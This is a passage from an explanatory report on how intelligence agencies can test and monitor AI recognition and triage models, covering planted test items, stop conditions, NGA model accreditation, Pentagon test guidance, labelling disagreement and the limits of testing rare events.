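Some models may change too quickly for a full test. According to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), soldiers can use GAMBLER, a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) field system, to train a new image-recognition model in hours or days instead of months. A unit in the field could at least hold back from training 59 pictures of the vehicle it is looking for and 59 of similar civilian vehicles, then check how many the new model identifies correctly.

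### Watch for decline, and decide when to stop

Once a system is in use, a few planted items a day can reveal a large drop in recall. Suppose the agency plants ten a day, or 70 a week, and the machine normally flags 95 per cent of them. The agency could set an alarm for any week in which the machine flags fewer than 60. That would almost never happen by chance if recall were still 95 per cent, but if recall fell to 70 per cent, the machine would flag only about 49. A smaller fall, to 90 per cent, could take several weeks to distinguish from bad luck.

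Planted items won't show whether the machine misses a new kind of call that nobody has thought to plant. Analysts should also read a small random sample of discarded items each day, record relevant items they discover late, and watch for unexplained changes in the number of flags for each region and language. The agency can also track how often analysts reject the machine's labels. If the rate falls from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, either the machine has improved or the analysts have stopped checking, and a few planted errors would show which.

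Hughes and colleagues call for continuous monitoring and regular adjustment of AI in intelligence work. The agency also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop using a system, because a commander in the middle of an operation will find reasons to keep going. The conditions might look like this:

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| The machine flags fewer than 60 of 70 planted calls in one language | Stops using it for that language, and searches the calls it has rejected since the last good week |
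| Analysts accept more than half of the planted errors | Gives them fewer items per shift, then tests them again |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Goes back to the previous version until the new one passes |
| A serious unsupported claim reaches a commander | Stops using the model to draft that type of report until it knows the cause |

Each condition needs a named person with the authority to act on it, preferably someone not responsible for meeting the operation's targets. Analysts also need another way to work, such as an older model or keyword search, and practice using it.

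### Model accreditation at the NGA

The NGA has the best-known public scheme for approving intelligence models. In 2024 it announced a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing its models (NGA, 2024). A model that passes therefore comes from a team with sound methods, but accreditation does not necessarily mean that the model reaches a particular recall where a commander wants to use it.

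By May 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had accredited two models, one for NGA Maven, its part of Project Maven, and one from a partner in the intelligence community. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said it had also set criteria for a model card, a document that describes a model. He wanted accreditation to be quick and repeatable, unlike the "onerous" process by which government computer systems get permission to operate.

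In 2026 the agency opened the scheme to companies. SpaceWatch.Global reported in May that an accreditation campaign for computer-vision models would run until 21 July. Brett Markham, the deputy director, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), the process takes 90 days, and accredited suppliers may have an advantage in winning contracts because their models count as vetted for operational use. Neither account mentions a minimum recall, a sample of discarded images or a trial with analysts. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* reports that the agency was also still asking industry about new analytic technology, and links this effort to the agency's continuing work on tools for accreditation.

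A commander told that a model has been "vetted for operational use" could easily read too much into the phrase. The NGA scheme's 90 days is three times the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting leading commercial models. The two mostly concern different kinds of model, but the same pressure to move quickly could spread to accreditation.

The agency has said more in public about speed than accuracy. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models ran, and that their delay had fallen by 80 per cent, but he gave no figure for how often they were right. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that NGA Maven has helped commanders with objectives that include improving the models "to meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives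 no test results. The last press figures, from 2024, put Maven well behind human analysts. The models may have caught up since, but if the agency has measured this, it could publish the comparison without revealing which objects its models recognise.

### The Pentagon's test guidance

The Department of Defense distinguishes developmental testing, done while engineers are building a system, from operational testing, in which the intended users try it under realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A four-arm trial would fit well into operational testing.

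For the earlier stage, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) two months later. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation about the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain that guidebooks go into more detail than the manuals that set out the department's requirements. Their topics include data quality, the use of artificial data, and the plan for how troops will use a system, and they invite readers to help with a second version of the guidebook.

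The Department of Defense test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" and says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urge the department to build testing into a system's life from the start instead of treating it as a single event. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that rigorous methods are more important than ever.

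It is unclear how much this guidance still shapes decisions in late 2026. The manual and the guidebook are policy, not statute, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive their requirements. The operational test office's staff was also cut by about half in 2025. The June memorandum ordered new standard methods by 3 October, and these may replace parts of both documents.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA also has a key role in a new government programme for testing companies' models. The programme is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. A general examination of a model might reveal dangerous abilities or security flaws, but it would not show how many of an analyst's Dari intercepts the model will miss.

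### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these tests need somebody to decide which items are relevant, and human labels can be uncertain, as Gelbard and Hamilton warned.

Labelling mistakes matter most when relevant items are rare. If readers wrongly mark 1 per cent of irrelevant intercepts as relevant, a sample of 3,000 will appear to contain about 30 misses, equivalent to about 950 in the whole pile, even if the machine has missed nothing. A second reader therefore has to examine every apparent miss. Failures to recognise relevant intercepts are harder to correct. If readers recognise only 80 per cent of the relevant intercepts they see, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 cannot rule out 116 misses in the whole pile, compared with 93 if they recognised them all, and recall could be as low as 45 per cent.

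Testers can reduce the problem by having two analysts label each item independently and putting disputed items in a separate category. Suppose both analysts call 100 items relevant and disagree about another 40, and the machine flags 95 of the agreed items and 20 of the disputed ones. Its recall is 95 per cent if the disputed items are irrelevant and 82 per cent if they are relevant, and it is more honest to report both figures than to choose one.

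### Events too rare to test

The events commanders most want warning of are rare. If an agency has records of three surprise attacks and the machine would have flagged the best warning of each, its recall for such warnings could still be as low as 37 per cent. A different sampling method would not fix this, because there are only three cases to sample.

The agency can test the machine on more common activity that often comes before an attack, such as fuel deliveries or cancelled leave. Good results would show that the machine finds those signs, but the next attacker may prepare differently. Invented scenarios have a similar limit, since they contain only what their writers thought of. For this kind of warning, an agency has good reason to keep some analysts reading material outside the machine's queue, whatever the test results.

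### Secret results and few testers

Outsiders can't repeat a test on secret material, and publishing detailed results would reveal to an adversary what the machine tends to miss. An agency could still show the error rates to cleared inspectors and publish its methods and sample sizes, which would at least let outsiders judge whether the test could have found a serious problem.

People who have the right clearance and no stake in the result are harder to find. One possibility is the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which employ 80,000 people. Some, including Sandia, already do secret work. Speakers from the laboratories told the 2026 conference that the laboratories do not compete with industry, according to SpaceWatch.Global. The laboratories have engineers who could design the trials, but they would need experienced intelligence analysts to label the material.

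Those analysts may become scarcer. At the same conference, John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked how anyone would reach a senior post if AI reduced the number of junior ones. Reading a random sample of discarded intercepts each day would give junior analysts some of the practice they might otherwise lose, and a senior colleague would have to check their answers anyway.
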